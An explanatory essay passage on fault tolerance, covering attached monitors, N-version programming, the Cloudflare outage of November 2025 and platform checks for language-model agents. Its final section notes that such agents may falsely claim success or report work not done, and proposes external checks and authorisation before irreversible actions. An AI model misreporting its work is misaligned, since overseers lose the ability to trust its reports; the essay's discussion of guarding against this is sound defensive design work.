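The claim about a finite list has a similar weakness. Nearly every failure fits a category as broad as "model error", but such a category gives the host little guidance. The more specific the categories, the more likely a new failure is to fit none of them. Haidarian and colleagues accept that the module will not always find a solution, but argue that it should at least stop a stuck robot from spinning its wheels.

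### Can robustness be added afterwards?

The loop's developers want to attach their module to existing systems. Haidarian and colleagues describe the connection as close to "plug-and-play", since a designer only has to identify the host system's expectations and the corrections it can make. They see this as an advantage over spacecraft fault protection, whose fixes are usually specific to one system. If this approach worked, engineers could make many brittle programs more robust without redesigning them.

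Davis rejected this approach in his chapter on the space station, about two decades before most of the work on the loop. He argued that robustness is a property of a system and of the model that describes it, and that a monitoring program cannot add it later. The monitor has to contain a model of the system, so a complex system needs a complex monitor. The more complex that model is, the harder it is to tell whether its assumptions still hold, which is what someone needs to know when an unanticipated event occurs.

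Davis wanted engineers to make the system itself easier to diagnose. One way is to use few connections between parts and send signals in only one direction, so that only parts upstream of a symptom can have caused it. In the circuit with three multipliers and two adders, a wrong value at one output could come from only three of the five parts. If every part affected every other, any of the five could be at fault. He also recommended simple designs, and tools that record the reasons for each design decision as engineers make it.

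The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of systems. Davis was mainly concerned with physical equipment such as life support, while the loop's hosts are mostly programs that learn, plan or hold conversations. Davis also worried about complex monitors, which the loop's developers try to avoid by giving their module very little knowledge of the world.

Schmill and colleagues concede more to Davis than "plug-and-play" suggests. Their module needs enough information about the host's sensors and actions to detect a problem. It can respond only if it can change how the host works or if the host can already carry out general advice such as "replan". For instance, if the car at the fence had measured its position only by counting wheel turns, no added module could have detected that it was stuck.

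The catalogue experiment by Dip and colleagues did not involve the loop. The same check was attached to three models and helped one far more than the other two, so its benefit depended on how the host model responded to the warning.

Two of the loop's developers later moved some way towards Davis's position. Cox, Oates and Perlis say that the module has no explicit model of itself, so it can't tell which tasks it is good at or whether it is getting close to an answer. They also discuss Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program. Like the loop, it treats a broken expectation as a sign of failure, but it does the same for events it could not predict and events it had not tried to predict. They argue for a new design that includes metacognition from the start, rather than adding the missing abilities to existing designs. Their argument is about reasoning programs, however, not about whether a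 life-support system should have fewer connections.

Attaching one unchanged module to several hosts that its developers had never seen would settle the dispute, but nobody seems to have tried this. On the evidence so far, an attached monitor can help when the host already measures the right things and has something useful to adjust. Both conditions depend on the host's original design, so Davis appears to be mostly right.

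### When independent programs fail together

A monitor can also be faulty. Adding a second monitor to check the first helps only if the two are unlikely to fail at the same time, because the second can be faulty too.

Designers have tried to achieve this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs the versions side by side and uses the majority result, so nobody has to write an acceptance test. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

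Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

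Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is valid in pure mathematics but not with limited precision, since angles of 0.01 and 0.02 degrees both have a cosine of 1.000000 to six decimal places. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

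Voting among three versions would still have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed 702 times in a million tests, while two or more versions in an average group of three failed together about 37 times. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

Shared mistakes affect recovery blocks in the same way. If the parcel company's alternate program failed on half the mornings when the primary did, the company would lack a good plan about once in 180 mornings instead of once in 850.

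The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that for extremely reliable systems, no experiment can show that versions fail independently. A program that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing.

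Writing several versions of a program used to be very expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made it much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with the method again. Versions written by one model, or by models trained on much the same text, may share even more mistakes than those written by students at two universities.

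### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. On 18 November 2025, one of its protective systems, Bot Management, stopped much of that traffic. Bot Management estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. It bases the estimate on traits called *features*, which are listed in a file, and the network receives a new copy of the file every few minutes.

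Cloudflare (2025) explains that at 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to read, so it began returning duplicate columns along with the usual ones. Bot Management normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200 to control memory use, but the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to go from about 60 to over 200.) The software correctly detected the excess, but nobody had written a response to it, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

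Some customers were on an older version of the software, which didn't crash. Instead, it gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Having two versions gave little protection because both depended on the same bad file, which caused an obvious failure in one and a silent failure in the other.

An automatic test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they first reached customers, but the team was not confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37. At first the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the engineers suspected an attack. Meanwhile, the tools that add debugging information to errors used so much computing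 power that they slowed the network further.

At 14:30 the team restored an earlier copy of the file, and most traffic recovered. A recovery block would have done this automatically. The software could have checked each new file for duplicates and counted its features before accepting it, and kept the previous file if the new one failed. Slightly outdated bot scores would have been much better than no service. Cloudflare plans to check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches that let engineers turn features off.

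Other protective systems have caused similar trouble. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* argues that such systems help far more than they hurt, but add complexity and with it new kinds of failure. The same blog describes an outage at Amazon's cloud service a few weeks earlier, in which automatic health checks tested new servers before the network was ready for them, wrongly marked healthy servers as faulty, and took them out of service. Engineers restored capacity by turning off the automatic response.

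Amazon then decided to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove. This is a good way to protect against a faulty monitor because it doesn't need a second monitor. If a health check can remove only a tenth of the servers before a person has to approve more, a faulty check does limited damage whatever is wrong with it. However, the system responds more slowly when more than a tenth of the servers really are broken.

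### Designing for language-model agents

Each of these designs relies on an assumption about the system it protects that may not be true of a language-model agent. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes several differences. An agent can behave differently when given the same input twice. It chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can check them all beforehand. Its actions affect the outside world, often irreversibly, and under pressure it may falsely claim to have succeeded.

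A designer can't write a limit and a response for each failure of such an agent, or give Livingstone a complete set of its broken modes. A recovery block needs no list of failures, but it must be able to undo what the program did, and an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a customer's records. When an action can't be undone, the acceptance test must come before it instead of after. Steinder and Franke point out that existing operating systems don't distinguish between actions that can be reversed, actions that can only be compensated for, such as a payment followed by a refund, and actions that are final. They want the platform that runs the agent to make this distinction and to require stronger authorisation for final actions.

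They also argue that the platform must provide the guarantees, because models cannot be relied on to find and correct their own mistakes. This is consistent with Kraishan's silent-failure trials, in which an instruction to check every result made almost no difference. Simple health checks are not enough either, because an agent can run normally and still report work it hasn't done.

This combines parts of both positions in the dispute over grafting. The platform would be a general component that serves different agents, as the loop's developers wanted, but would have to be designed so that agents could act only through it. Steinder and Franke propose thirteen basic functions for such a platform and describe software that provides some of them. Their paper is mainly a proposal, and whether such a platform would reduce failures is a separate question.

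Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. Before each payment, the platform could check that the supplier is on an approved list, that the amount matches an invoice, and that nobody has already paid that invoice. These checks would stop a duplicate payment whether a lost reply, a misread document or an invented invoice number had caused it, so nobody would have to list the ways the agent could go wrong. They would not stop the agent from paying for goods that never arrived, unless somebody had thought to add a check of the delivery records.
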